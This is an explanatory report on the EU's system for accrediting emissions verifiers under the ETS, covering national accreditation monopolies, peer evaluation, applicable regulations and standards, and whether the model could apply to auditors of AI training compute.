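# How the EU accredits emissions verifiers, and whether the system could serve AI compute auditors

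## Who checks whom in EU emissions reporting

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a market in the right to emit greenhouse gases. It began in 2005 and covers power stations, factories, flights and shipping in the 27 Member States, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, plus power plants in Northern Ireland. It covers about 40% of the EU's total emissions, according to the European Commission's report *On the Functioning of the European Carbon Market in 2024* (2025). The EU issues fewer allowances each year, and a company must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it has to account for. The company counts those tonnes itself, then hires a private firm, called a verifier, to check the count.

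In the EU, private firms called verifiers check other companies' emissions reports. A steelmaker in Poland has a stake in whether a cement plant in Ireland reports its emissions honestly, because both draw on the same pool of allowances, but the steelmaker has probably never heard of the plant's verifier. So that companies can trust verifiers in other countries, the EU has national accreditation bodies (NABs) check them. The NABs evaluate one another through an association called European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), and the European Commission oversees that arrangement.

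### One plant's report, from Ireland to Brussels

A hypothetical cement plant in Ireland emits 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year. Before the year starts, it needs a monitoring plan listing the meters, scales and laboratory analyses it will use to calculate its emissions. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to approve the plan, so the plant cannot switch to whichever method gives the lowest figure. The EPA is Ireland's competent authority, the term for the public regulator that runs the EU ETS in each country. It does not charge plants for the approval. Elsewhere, the fee for a permit and plan ranged from about EUR 19 in Poland to about EUR 9,300 in Northern Ireland in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), a companion to its market report. During the year, the plant records its fuel and raw materials at its own expense and calculates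 its emissions. It must send the EPA a verified report by 31 March of the next year.

The verifier checks the reported emissions figure and the method behind it. Its duties come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), the Accreditation and Verification Regulation (AVR). The verifier must work with professional scepticism and in the public interest, and it must be independent of the plant and the EPA. Independence from the EPA matters in practice because the verifier must report any breach of the EU's monitoring rules, even if the EPA approved the plant's monitoring plan.

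The obvious weak point is that the plant pays for its own verification. A verifier that runs into trouble needs more hours, and the client has little wish to pay for them. Article 9 of the AVR partly addresses this by requiring the contract to let the verifier charge for extra time when, for example, the plant's data systems turn out to be more complex than expected. But the verifier still has a reason to please the client, because it wants next year's contract.

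An accreditation body therefore has to check the verifier. For a Dutch verifier, that body is RvA. RvA assesses competence by checking whether the firm has the staff, organisation, quality management and confidentiality rules that the job demands, but it does not recalculate the 600,000 tonnes. INAB, the Irish accreditation body, explains in *About Greenhouse Gas Verifiers* that a firm also needs a record of stable operation, typically at least three months, before it can apply. If the firm passes, the accreditation body issues a certificate and must then keep monitoring the firm.

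Verifiers usually pay fees for their own assessment, so here too the party being examined provides the money. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), the EU's general law on accreditation, sets the safeguards. It requires a NAB to operate on a not-for-profit basis and bars it from owning shares in the bodies it assesses. The NAB's government must give it enough money and staff, including for public-policy work that does not pay for itself.

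It is not unusual for a verifier accredited in the Netherlands to check an Irish emissions report. The European Commission counted five active verifiers for Irish installations (the legal term for plants and factories) in 2024, all accredited in other countries, and Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, had accredited none. INAB had earlier arranged for its Dutch counterpart, RvA, to accredit Ireland-based verifiers on its behalf until INAB gained international recognition in this field.

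RvA's counterparts in other countries examine it through a process called peer evaluation, which EA organises. They review its conduct, including whether it is free of commercial pressure and conflicts of interest and has enough competent people. The Commission and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) help finance EA's annual work programme.

The Commission, the last checker in the chain, recognises EA as the body in charge of peer evaluation and, together with the Member States, oversees the rules and operation of that system. It does not assess RvA or the cement plant itself. If RvA falls short, Regulation 765/2008 makes the Dutch government responsible for correcting the problem and informing the Commission. The chain therefore ends with publicly funded institutions that answer to governments and parliaments.

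The EPA stands outside this chain, but it receives the verified report and can check it again. The share of reports that competent authorities analyse in detail varies widely. According to the European Commission's figures for 2024, Ireland analysed 95% of installations' reports in detail, Germany 27%, Belgium 10% and Sweden 5%. A country with a low share relies heavily on its verifiers. If a report is late, or the verifier cannot give a clean opinion, the authority makes its own conservative estimate of the emissions. Authorities in 12 countries did so for 62 installations in 2024.

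Once the EPA has accepted the figure, the plant has until 30 September to surrender its allowances. It pays a penalty of EUR 100, adjusted for inflation, for each allowance it fails to surrender, and still owes the missing allowance.

### What accreditation means in law

EU law distinguishes between accreditation, certification and licensing, which mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. The differences determine what a reader may conclude from a certificate.

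The broadest term is conformity assessment, which Article 2 of Regulation 765/2008 defines as the process of demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body meets specified requirements. A body that does this work, such as a testing laboratory or an inspection firm, is a conformity assessment body. Verifiers are also conformity assessment bodies, although the definition does not mention emissions reports. The AVR requires verifiers to be accredited and applies Regulation 765/2008 wherever it has no accreditation rule of its own.

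Accreditation is a judgement about the assessor. The same Article 2 defines it as a NAB's attestation that a conformity assessment body meets harmonised standards, and any extra rules for the sector, to carry out a specific activity. (Harmonised standards are European standards that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request.) Each Member State has only one body with the authority to give that attestation. Article 3 of the AVR applies the definition to emissions and adds the AVR's own requirements. Under Article 44 of the AVR, a verifier needs accreditation for the type of activity it is verifying, so a firm accredited only for airlines cannot sign off a cement plant's emissions report.

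Verification is a judgement about a report. Article 3 of the AVR defines it circularly, as "the activities carried out by a verifier to issue a verification report", but other definitions in the article make the task clearer. A verifier must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning "a high but not absolute level of assurance", that the report is free from material misstatement. A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the data. It is material if, alone or together with others, it exceeds a set threshold or could change how the authority treats the report.

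A certification body attests that a product, a management system or a person meets a standard, and the holder can use the certificate until it expires. A verifier's opinion covers one report for one period. A plant could hold a valid certificate for its management system and still report its emissions incorrectly. EA treats certification and verification as separate activities. The *EA Report to Global ACI and REGIONS June 2026* (2026) lists three kinds of certification, each with its own standard, and puts validation and verification under another heading.

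A licence is permission from the state to do something. The cement plant's greenhouse gas emissions permit is a licence in this sense. Accreditation is a finding about competence and does not itself permit anything. But the AVR bars anyone without accreditation from verifying a company's report, except natural persons "otherwise authorised", so for verifiers it works much like a licence.

In designation, by contrast, a ministry or other authority appoints a body to a task. Product safety law uses designation for "notified bodies", which assess products against EU rules. Accreditation is the preferred way for such a body to prove its competence, but the authority still decides whether to appoint it. A government may also choose bodies without using accreditation, but under Article 5 of Regulation 765/2008 it must then send the Commission and every other Member State the documents they need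 to verify those bodies' competence. Accreditation avoids this heavy burden, because without it each country has to judge the foreign firm for itself.

### A competent verifier can still sign a wrong figure

Suppose a fault in the cement plant's weighing equipment leaves 18,000 tonnes out of the report, which shows 582,000. The verifier sends qualified people, follows its procedures and tests a sample of the records, but misses the fault and issues a clean opinion. RvA's certificate is still accurate, because the verifier is competent to verify cement plants, even though the reported figure is wrong. The AVR calls the risk that a verifier does not detect a material misstatement "detection risk".

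A NAB that learned of the mistake would consider what it showed about the verifier. A pattern of missed faults could justify suspending the verifier's certificate, though a single one might be bad luck. The EPA would be responsible for correcting the plant's figure.

In 2024, authorities in Belgium, France, Lithuania and Poland rejected reports from 37 installations that verifiers had already checked, 14 for non-compliance and 23 for other reasons, according to the European Commission. That year, national accreditation bodies across the system suspended one verifier, in Romania, narrowed the accreditation of two others, in Denmark and France, and withdrew no accreditations.

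The Commission concludes from the small number of sanctions that verifiers comply well with the rules. That may well be true, but the numbers are weak evidence for it, because authorities can reject a report only for errors they find, and several examine few reports closely. France accounts for 30 of the 37 rejections, which suggests that countries differ in how readily they reject reports or in how they record rejections.

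### Why a tonne has to mean the same everywhere

An emissions report in effect determines how much a plant owes for its emissions. In one of its calculations, the European Commission assumes an average carbon price of EUR 75 a tonne. At that price, the cement plant's 600,000 tonnes correspond to allowances worth EUR 45 million, whether the plant bought them or received some of them free. The 18,000 missing tonnes would save it EUR 1.35 million. *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026), from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, puts trading in EU carbon markets at EUR 777 billion in 2025.

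Under-reporting at one plant can raise emissions in other countries. The EU limits emissions by limiting allowances, and a plant that under-reports by 18,000 tonnes keeps 18,000 allowances it should have surrendered. It can sell them to a company in another country, which may then emit that amount. Total emissions then exceed the cap, even though both companies have surrendered enough allowances to cover what they reported. If one country's verifiers were routinely lenient, its companies would also pay less to comply than companies elsewhere.

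Every government has an interest in the quality of every other government's verifiers, but none could inspect them all. An EU inspectorate could also have supplied a common standard, but it would have had to check more than 12,000 companies' reports in the first three months of each year. The EU instead set common requirements for private verifiers and obliged national authorities to accept the work of those accredited by any national accreditation body that has passed peer evaluation. European co-operation for Accreditation calls this ["accredited once, accepted everywhere"]. The arrangement helps small countries, six of which had only foreign verifiers at work in 2024.

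### The number of operators and verifiers

The European Commission counted 8,704 installations, 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies in the EU ETS in 2024, or 12,410 in all. National accreditation bodies had accredited 94 verifiers for installations and 17 for aviation. The two groups may overlap, because one firm can hold both accreditations. Germany had the most verifiers for installations, with 17, followed by Poland with eight.

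That makes roughly one verifier for every 93 installations. The true number of installations per verifier is probably somewhat lower, because the list of 23 countries behind the figure of 94 has no entry for Italy, a large participant in the system. The 146 accreditations that EA counted at the end of 2021 are not evidence of a decline, since they covered greenhouse gas validation and verification in general. The figures for 2024 are also a year behind, as the Commission adopted its report on the 2025 market on 9 November 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Mercado europeo del carbono en 2025* (2026).

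It is harder to say whether the same layers of oversight could work for auditors who check how much computing power AI developers used in training. Like emissions, that quantity is difficult for outsiders to observe themselves.

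## The national accreditation body and its legal monopoly

A verifier whose only office is in Italy must normally apply for accreditation to Accredia, Italy's national accreditation body (NAB). Italy has no other accreditor, and EU law lets the verifier apply abroad only in a few situations. Every other NAB in the EU holds the same position in its own country. NABs may not compete with one another for verifiers, although the verifiers they accredit compete for clients.

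### One accreditor per country

Article 4 of Regulation 765/2008 requires each Member State to appoint a single national accreditation body (NAB). Under Article 3, the rules also cover voluntary accreditation, so a laboratory that chooses to be accredited has to go to the same body as an emissions verifier, even if the law does not require its accreditation.

A government can run accreditation itself or delegate it to another organisation. If it delegates, it must formally recognise the organisation and entrust it with accreditation "as a public authority activity". This status is appropriate because a NAB can keep a firm out of a regulated market by refusing a certificate, or end its business there by withdrawing one. Governments must provide a way to appeal against a NAB's decision or its failure to make one.

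Several rules keep the NAB out of the market it supervises. It may not verify emissions reports or offer any other service that its applicants sell. It may not sell consultancy either, because a NAB that had advised a verifier on its quality system would later have to assess its own advice. Article 6, on the "principle of non-competition", forbids a NAB to compete with the bodies it assesses or with other NABs. A NAB must also be not-for-profit, but according to recital 14 (recitals are the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law), it may charge for its services and earn more than it spends, as long as the surplus does not enrich its owners or members.

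Article 8 regulates the NAB's internal organisation. The people who decide whether to accredit a verifier must be competent and must not have assessed it themselves. An assessor who has spent days with a verifier's staff may have come to like them, and a colleague without those ties can judge the findings more impartially, though the colleague still depends on what the assessor wrote down. The NAB must also monitor its own staff's performance, protect confidential information and publish audited annual accounts. It must check that the bodies it accredits do not burden companies unnecessarily, given a company's size and sector.

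Article 9 requires the government to check regularly that the NAB still meets the requirements of Article 8, and to take "the utmost account" of what other countries' NABs found when they examined it.

### Companies, associations and state agencies

The Regulation does not prescribe a legal form for the national accreditation body, and countries have chosen different ones. Germany's DAkkS is a limited company owned by the federal government, German states and the country's main industry federation. France's COFRAC is a private non-profit association. Ireland's INAB is part of the Health and Safety Authority, a state agency. All three charge the organisations they assess. DAkkS and COFRAC get most of their income from these fees, while INAB is also supported by the Authority's budget.

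The legislators intended NABs to live on fees. Recital 17 of the Regulation describes accreditation as "in principle" a self-supporting activity. But a verifier that is dissatisfied with its NAB cannot normally take its fee to another, whereas a plant can hire a different verifier the next year.

The German example also shows a limit of the ownership rules. Article 4 forbids a NAB from owning shares in the bodies it assesses, but it does not forbid an industry federation from owning shares in a NAB. The safeguard in that case is Article 8's more general requirement that a NAB be independent of the bodies it assesses and of commercial pressure, which is harder to check than a list of shareholders.

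### Separation from the emissions regulator

The Accreditation and Verification Regulation (AVR) adds further requirements for accrediting emissions verifiers in the European Union. Article 55 gives this work to the same national accreditation body (NAB) that accredits laboratories and certifiers, so no country needs a special accreditor for emissions. Article 57 requires the NAB to have "full independence" from verifiers. The NAB may subcontract some activities, but it must make every final accreditation decision itself.

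Regulation 765/2008 already requires a clear line between the NAB's tasks and those of "other national authorities". The AVR's most important addition is an express requirement that the NAB be distinct from the competent authority, such as Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in structure as well as in tasks.

A verifier has to report breaches of the monitoring rules, even in a plan the EPA approved. If the EPA also controlled the verifier's accreditation, the verifier would have a good reason to keep quiet about the EPA's mistakes. An understaffed regulator might also be tempted to accredit verifiers who never gave it extra work.

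The drawback of separation is that the EPA is most likely to notice when a verifier has signed a bad report, but only the NAB can act on it. The AVR therefore requires the competent authority to tell the NAB each year about any breaches by verifiers that it has found. The NAB must treat this information as a complaint and respond within three months.

### Why accreditors may not compete

Suppose a country had two accreditors. One sends assessors to watch a verifier's staff at several plants and insists that the verifier correct every fault they find. The other visits a single plant and finds little to object to. Both certificates have the same legal effect, so a cement plant has no reason to pay more for a verifier with the stricter accreditor. The verifier would save money by moving to the lenient accreditor, and the strict one would lose fees until it relaxed its inspections.

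The European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 19 that competition between NABs could turn accreditation into a commercial activity, which would not fit its role as "the last level of control" in the chain. EA, the association of NABs, warns in its *Position on the revision of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 on accreditation* (2025) that several accreditors in one country would lead to "accreditation shopping".

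The argument is sound as far as it goes. Accreditation exists partly because verifiers have a reason to please the plants that pay them, and competing accreditors would have the same reason to please verifiers. But the argument isn't backed by measurements. In recital 10, the legislators reported that some countries had been more rigorous than others before 2008, but they attributed this to the absence of common rules, not to competition. EA can point to a system that has worked since the Regulation took effect in 2010. However, its members hold the monopolies it defends, and its paper contains no comparison with a country where accreditors compete.

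The monopoly doesn't stop plants from seeking out lenient verifiers abroad, because a plant may hire a verifier from any EU country, as the Irish plants do. If one country's NAB were lenient, its verifiers could charge less and attract plants from elsewhere. A large verification firm could even open a subsidiary there. Only a check on the NABs themselves can address this, so the Regulation combines the national monopolies with compulsory peer evaluation.

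### When a verifier may apply abroad

Some countries are too small to give an accreditor enough work. Article 4 of Regulation 765/2008 requires their governments to use another country's NAB "as far as possible", and the AVR requires this for emissions verifiers without that qualification. The government must inform the Commission and the other Member States, and its verifiers then apply to the chosen NAB. The rule also covers a country that has a NAB but finds a particular field uneconomic, so it can accredit laboratories itself and have another country's NAB accredit its emissions verifiers. If a country has no NAB and its government has not chosen a foreign one, the verifier can choose for itself.

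Article 7 also lets a verifier apply to a foreign NAB if its own NAB does not accredit the activity or has not passed peer evaluation for it. For example, if a NAB has passed peer evaluation for laboratories but not for emissions verification, verifiers in its country can apply abroad on this ground, but laboratories cannot. The foreign NAB must tell the home NAB about the application, and the home NAB may take part as an observer.

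Even then, the verifier may prefer to use its home country's NAB. Under Article 67 of the AVR, other countries must accept certificates from a NAB that has not completed its peer evaluation, as long as EA has started the evaluation and has not found a breach of the AVR. This lets a new NAB begin work without waiting for a long evaluation to finish. Until it finishes, though, other countries are relying on a NAB whose compliance EA has not confirmed.

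The NAB's monopoly has a wider exception for individuals. Article 55 of the AVR allows a Member State to let natural persons work as verifiers with a certificate from a national authority other than the NAB, instead of accreditation. Every other Member State must accept this certificate as it would one from a NAB. The authority must have "a level of credibility equivalent" to that of a NAB that has passed peer evaluation, and the government must send the other Member States documents to support this before the authority certifies anyone.

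Equivalent credibility is a demanding standard, but there is little procedure for checking it. Assessors from other countries examine a NAB, but the AVR does not require them to examine a certifying authority. Instead, the authority's own government reviews it periodically and informs the Commission. A Polish steelmaker judging the competence of an individual verifier in another country therefore has to trust that country's government more than it would if the verifier were an accredited firm.

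### The laboratory with an American certificate

None of these exceptions helps a firm whose NAB is competent but has not accredited it. In *Analisi G. Caracciolo srl v Regione Siciliana* (Case C-142/20, 2021), a laboratory in Sicily tested whether such a firm could turn to an accreditor outside the EU. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it could not.

The Caracciolo laboratory ran analyses that food businesses needed for their own safety checks. Italian law required such laboratories to be accredited to the international standard for testing laboratories by a recognised accreditor that itself followed the international standard for accreditors. The law did not name Accredia, and the laboratory based its case on that omission.

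The laboratory had applied to Accredia in 2012, and the Region of Sicily put it on the list of approved laboratories while the application was pending. The application failed, and the region removed the laboratory from the list in 2017. By then it had held a certificate from Perry Johnson Laboratory Accreditation (PJLA), a US company, for about three years. The laboratory went to court, and in July 2017 a regional judge ordered Sicily to put it back on the list provisionally. An appeal court reversed the order in September. The laboratory then lost the main case and appealed, and the Sicilian appeal court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Regulation 765/2008.

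The laboratory's best argument was that PJLA and Accredia were equally good. Both had signed the mutual recognition arrangement of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), a worldwide association of accreditors, so both had to meet the same technical standards. The laboratory argued that if Accredia accepted PJLA as a peer for international trade, Sicily had no reason to reject PJLA's certificate.

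The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out accreditation by a non-EU body, even one that can show qualifications equivalent to the NAB's. The Court accepted that ILAC members must show that they meet international standards, but held that a NAB must also exercise public authority on behalf of a Member State and satisfy Article 8's requirements on independence, impartiality and competence. ILAC's arrangement also serves a different purpose, helping countries accept one another's test results in trade.

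Technical skill does not give an organisation the right to accredit in the EU, and the ruling did not find that PJLA did poor work. A private institute with deep expertise in AI would also be barred from accrediting auditors of computing power there.

The laboratory also argued that the monopoly itself breached the EU's freedom to provide services, its competition rules and its guarantee of equal treatment. The Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that NABs take a direct part in the exercise of public authority because they make binding decisions, monitor firms and impose sanctions. The EU treaties exempt such activity from the rules on free movement of services. The competition-law ban on abusing a dominant position applies only to "undertakings", and a NAB is not one because it operates without profit and may not compete. The equality argument failed for the same reasons.

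The judgment affected more than one laboratory. RvA's *Dutch Accreditation Counsil satisfied with European Court of Justice ruling* acknowledged that American accreditors were also active in the Netherlands and that a few Dutch bodies held their certificates. It added that the ruling extends to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. DAkkS's *ECJ classifies accreditations from third countries as unlawful* welcomed the decision but noted that the Court had left open how long test results and certificates from firms with non-EU accreditation would remain valid. DAkkS advised such firms in Germany to contact it and arrange a transfer.

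### Fees, delays and weak accreditors

A sole supplier can overcharge without losing customers. The not-for-profit rule stops a NAB's owners from taking the excess as profit, but it does not make the NAB efficient. A NAB with too many managers can still break even every year by raising its fees. Its published accounts let outsiders see what it spends, but after the Caracciolo judgment, a verifier cannot use the EU rule against abuse of a dominant position to challenge a high fee.

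In recital 19, the legislators answer the cost objection by arguing that a single certificate valid throughout the EU saves firms from paying for several, which would be "added cost without added value". A verifier that works in ten countries does save money this way, but the saving comes from each country's duty to accept the others' certificates, and that duty could in principle exist with two or three accreditors in each country. EA argues, more convincingly, that competition would put accreditors under pressure to cut costs, which would lead them to inspect less. In support of the present framework, EA also cites the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2022) and an evaluation from the same year, in which the Commission weighed costs against benefits and judged the accreditation rules efficient.

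A slow accreditation decision can hurt a verifier more than the fee does. Plants must submit their verified reports by 31 March, so a new verifier accredited in April has missed most of a year's business. Regulation 765/2008 sets no deadline for the NAB's decision. It does require that a verifier be able to appeal if the NAB fails to decide, but an appeal also takes time, and a new verifier may not want to start a legal dispute with the only body that can accredit it.

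In *ECJ prohibits "accreditation shopping" in third countries* (2021), the law firm Noerr concluded from the Caracciolo case that firms still depend on "a good relationship" with their NAB, and that a firm that wants a foreign one must first move its registered office abroad, with all the economic and tax consequences. Moving is hardly an option for a small verifier.

The hardest objection to answer is that a NAB can pass peer evaluation and still do its job badly. Its verifiers cannot switch to another NAB under Article 7, because that exception applies only when the NAB has not passed. The remaining checks are supervision by the government and the other NABs, along with complaints and appeals. These work better against a harsh NAB than a lenient one. A verifier that fails its assessment has reason to appeal, but one that passes too easily has no reason to complain, and neither does a plant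 that likes having a lax verifier. Someone else has to notice the problem, most likely a competent authority that reads the verifiers' reports closely, but several authorities read few of them.

Competition would not obviously make accreditors less lenient. It would let unhappy verifiers switch accreditors, but the verifiers most eager to leave a strict accreditor are not the ones the public should want to accommodate. The case for keeping the monopoly is therefore stronger on leniency than on fees or delay. But fees and delay could also be reduced without competition, by publishing a comparison of charges or setting a deadline for decisions.

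### The pending revision

The Commission is preparing to change Regulation 765/2008 as part of a package called the European Product Act. The Regulation belongs to the New Legislative Framework, a set of general EU rules for products, which the Commission is reviewing together with its rules on technical standards and on market surveillance (checks on products already on sale). According to *European product act*, a paper by Ashton for the European Parliament's research service, the Commission planned to publish the proposals in the third quarter of 2026, probably in September. The Commission consulted the public on the framework from 12 November 2025 to 4 February 2026, and conformity assessment bodies were one of the three main themes in the replies.

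EA published its position on 7 November 2025, just before the consultation opened. It asks the Commission to keep one NAB per country, non-commercial operation and peer evaluation, and to avoid "competition or alternative accreditation structures". Governments can currently appoint the notified bodies that assess products without relying on accreditation, but EA wants to make accreditation the only accepted proof of their competence. EA also wants the revised Regulation to explicitly consider emerging sectors, including artificial intelligence, and NABs to develop expertise in them. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants NABs to accredit AI auditors, although EA does not name any particular kind of AI assessment.

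In their January 2026 paper *European Product Act*, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC similarly ask the Commission to keep harmonised standards as the basis for accreditation and warn against parallel processes.

Proposals for a central EU agency do not aim to replace the NABs. The Commission has suggested an EU market surveillance authority, and Ashton records support for the idea from the French government and the industry associations BusinessEurope and Orgalim. The authority would deal with unsafe products, many of them bought online from outside the EU, rather than the competence of verifiers. On 5 October 2026 the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing and certification companies, proposed developing the idea into an EU Product Compliance Agency with four closely linked fields of work. It argued that Member States still apply, supervise and enforce the common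 product rules too differently.

The TÜV-Verband described the reform of the New Legislative Framework as still to come. A day later the Commission proposed new rules on standardisation, which are separate from the accreditation rules. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to speed up European standard-setting and involve more small firms. Until the Parliament and the Council amend Regulation 765/2008, each Member State must keep to a single national accreditation body.

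## The rules and standards a verifier is accredited against

A Dutch firm that wants to verify cement plants' emissions has to show RvA, the Dutch NAB, that it meets requirements from several sources. The European Commission wrote the law, international committees wrote the standards, and the NABs jointly wrote another document through EA. Some of these texts bind the verifier, and others bind RvA. The Commission's guidance notes are not formally binding on either.

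### The law

The AVR ranks above the other documents. It is an implementing regulation, so it applies in every Member State without national legislation. One of its stricter rules limits how long a lead auditor, the person who directs a verification, can work on the same installation. After five consecutive years, the auditor must take a three-year break from it. The Commission added this rule in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2084* (2020) and counts only work since the start of 2021, so the first auditors had to step aside in 2026.

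The verification firm can keep the client indefinitely. If it verifies the same company two years in a row, it must consider the risk to its impartiality and take steps to reduce it. The rotation rule keeps an auditor from growing too close to a plant's staff, but it doesn't address the firm's interest in renewing the contract.

The Commission issued the first version of these rules as Regulation 600/2012 and replaced it with the present AVR from 2019 to clarify and simplify the system. The 2020 amendment added the verification of production data and allowed virtual site visits in emergencies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1321* (2024) extended the AVR to large municipal waste incinerators and to companies that supply fuel for buildings and road transport, which are covered by a separate trading system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) extended it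 to reports on companies' climate-neutrality targets and on the non-CO2 warming effects of flights. The current consolidated text dates from 22 June 2025, when that amendment took effect.

NABs accredit verifiers by activity group, as listed in Annex I of the AVR. Cement clinker is in group 6, along with lime, glass, ceramics and gypsum products, while oil refining is in group 2. Anyone who verifies the data behind a plant's free allowances also needs accreditation for group 98. (The EU's carbon levy on imports uses activity groups in the same way.) The groups are broad, so a firm accredited for cement may have most of its experience in glass. The AVR therefore requires a verifier to check, before it accepts a job, that it has the right people for that plant.

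### The standards for verifiers

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a private federation of national standards bodies. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Annex II of the AVR requires emissions verifiers to follow ISO 14065, the harmonised standard for bodies that verify greenhouse gas statements. The prefix EN, as in EN ISO 14065, marks the version that CEN, the European standards organisation, has adopted.

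ISO 14065 mostly concerns the verifier as an organisation. For example, the firm must have enough liability cover for its work. In *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), a guidance note on the standard, the European Commission accepts insurance, a contingency fund or capital reserves as cover. The NAB checks that the verifier has considered how expensive its mistakes could be for a plant and has discussed this risk with its insurer, but does not decide how much cover the verifier should buy.

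ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote ISO/IEC 17029, which applies to bodies that verify or validate claims in any field. Verification concerns what has already happened, such as last year's emissions, while validation concerns assumptions about the future. The standard requires someone who took no part in a verification to review it before the firm issues its opinion.

ISO 14065 predates ISO/IEC 17029 and was originally a separate standard for greenhouse gases. After ISO/IEC 17029 appeared in 2019, ISO rewrote ISO 14065 to build on it. The 2020 edition of ISO 14065 incorporates the general requirements of ISO/IEC 17029 and adds requirements for environmental information, including but no longer limited to greenhouse gas statements. A verifier that meets the 2020 edition therefore also meets ISO/IEC 17029.

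Neither standard sets the rules of a particular scheme. In the EU ETS, the AVR sets how large an error counts as material and when a verifier must visit a plant. A NAB could therefore in principle use the general standard, ISO/IEC 17029, to assess a firm that checks how much computing power an AI developer used. The standard would cover the firm's organisation and procedures, but someone else would have to write the rules for counting the computation.

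### The rules for accreditation bodies

RvA must itself meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which Annex III of the AVR makes binding on NABs that accredit emissions verifiers. According to the Commission's guidance note on this standard, *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), members of an assessment team must tell the NAB about any existing relationship with the verifier before they start.

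Under the standard, an organisation that shares an owner with the NAB may sell consultancy only if it has different top managers and a clearly different name and logo. It must also have no way to influence the NAB's assessments, and its staff may not take part in accreditation decisions. Without these conditions, an owner could get around the ban on NABs selling consultancy by setting up a sister company.

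The AVR adds requirements specific to emissions. Under Article 58, for instance, each assessment team must include someone who knows how companies in the relevant activity group monitor and report their emissions, so a team that only knew how to audit management systems would not qualify.

*EA document for accreditation of Verification Bodies* (EA-6/03, 2022) is meant to ensure that national accreditation bodies (NABs) assess emissions verifiers in the same way. A working group of the certification committee at European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) wrote the document, which includes rules on which verifications NABs should observe. It isn't legislation, but EA classes it as mandatory for its members, the NABs, and a NAB that ignores it risks being faulted when other NABs evaluate it.

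EA-6/03 also affects verifiers, because the NABs assess them against it. Under EA-6/03, a verifier can't examine three of a company's ten similar plants and draw conclusions about the rest, because a sample of plants does not provide enough evidence for an opinion on each plant's report. The verifier also has to keep its records for at least ten years.

EA-6/03 uses "shall" for provisions that reflect legal requirements and "should" for recognised ways of meeting them. Most of the "should" provisions refer to the Commission's guidance notes, which help with cases that the law leaves unclear. For example, the AVR bars the person who carries out a verification from also doing its independent review, which seems to rule out a verifier who works alone. The 2012 note on ISO 14065 explains that such a verifier can hire a second qualified person for the review.

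Representatives of the Member States unanimously endorsed both 2012 notes, but both carry a disclaimer that they are not legally binding. The same disclaimer appears in the guidance for fuel suppliers (*The Accreditation and Verification Regulation*, 2025) and for aviation (*The Accreditation and Verification Regulation*, 2026).

In practice a verifier can hardly ignore EA-6/03 or the Commission's guidance. Under EA-6/03, a firm that departs from either can be accredited only if it shows that its approach is equivalent. A small firm with an unusual but sound method may decide that proving equivalence would cost more than doing what other firms do.

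### Presumption of conformity

The AVR and the standards overlap, so Article 4 of the AVR contains a presumption of conformity to save NABs from checking the same thing twice. If a verifier shows that it meets a harmonised standard, or part of one, and the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the NAB must presume that the verifier also meets the corresponding requirements of the AVR. According to the 2012 note on ISO 14065, a NAB that disagrees bears the burden of proof, whereas EA's rule on guidance puts that burden on the verifier.

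The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so the verifier must separately demonstrate that it meets any AVR requirement the standard leaves out. The 2012 note contains a table of such requirements, including auditor competence, impartiality and nearly the whole process of verifying a report. The presumption saves the most work on matters such as the verifier's legal status, governance and handling of appeals.

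In 2020 the Commission went further and excluded some duties from the presumption altogether, even where a standard covers them. In the recitals to the amendment, it explained that this was important to preserve the principles for verification in the EU ETS Directive, the law that created the trading system. The exceptions are:

- Article 7(1) and (4), on the aim of a verification and what the verifier must assess;
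- Article 22, on dealing with errors and breaches of the rules;
- Articles 27(1) and 28, on the verifier's opinion and when it must conclude that it had too little to go on;
- Articles 31 and 32, on when a verifier may skip a site visit.

The Commission has since added similar exceptions for fuel suppliers' reports, as shown in Better Regulation's *Article 4 Presumption of conformity*, which reproduces the version in force since January 2025.

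Site visits illustrate the effect. Suppose a firm takes on a small gas-fired heating plant with simple, reliable data. The AVR lets verifiers skip the visit to some plants of this kind, but not in their first year with a client or after two consecutive reporting periods without a visit. Even with excellent procedures and full evidence that it meets ISO 14065, the firm still has to visit the plant, and its NAB can't presume that it did.

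### Which edition counts

ISO revises its standards regularly. The AVR does not name an edition of any of them, so a new edition can replace an old one without a change in the law. Annex II describes ISO 14065 only by its subject, as the standard "concerning requirements for greenhouse gas validation and verification bodies", and Annex III refers to the standard for accreditors in the same way.

The documents that apply the AVR name different editions of the standards. EA's June 2022 version of EA-6/03 relies on EN ISO 14065:2013, although it states that the next revision will adopt ISO/IEC 17029 and EN ISO 14065:2021, the European version of the 2020 edition. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/1835* (2020), the Commission published the reference of EN ISO/IEC 17029:2019 and found it suitable for verifiers under the AVR, but did not mention ISO 14065. According to an Estonian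 version of the Commission's general guidance on the AVR from Keskkonnaamet (2026), the country's Environmental Board, the guidance was updated in February 2022 to reflect the revisions of ISO 14065 and ISO/IEC 17011. This optional guidance was therefore more up to date than EA's mandatory document for a while in 2022.

The presumption applies to the 2020 edition of ISO 14065 only if the European Commission has published a reference to it. The Commission's *The new legislative framework and the eco-management audit scheme* lists the five relevant publications, the latest from February 2026, and none covers that edition. Two, from June 2018 and October 2019, predate it. The others are the 2020 decision, one from 2024 on medical laboratories and one from 2026 on biobanks, which store biological samples.

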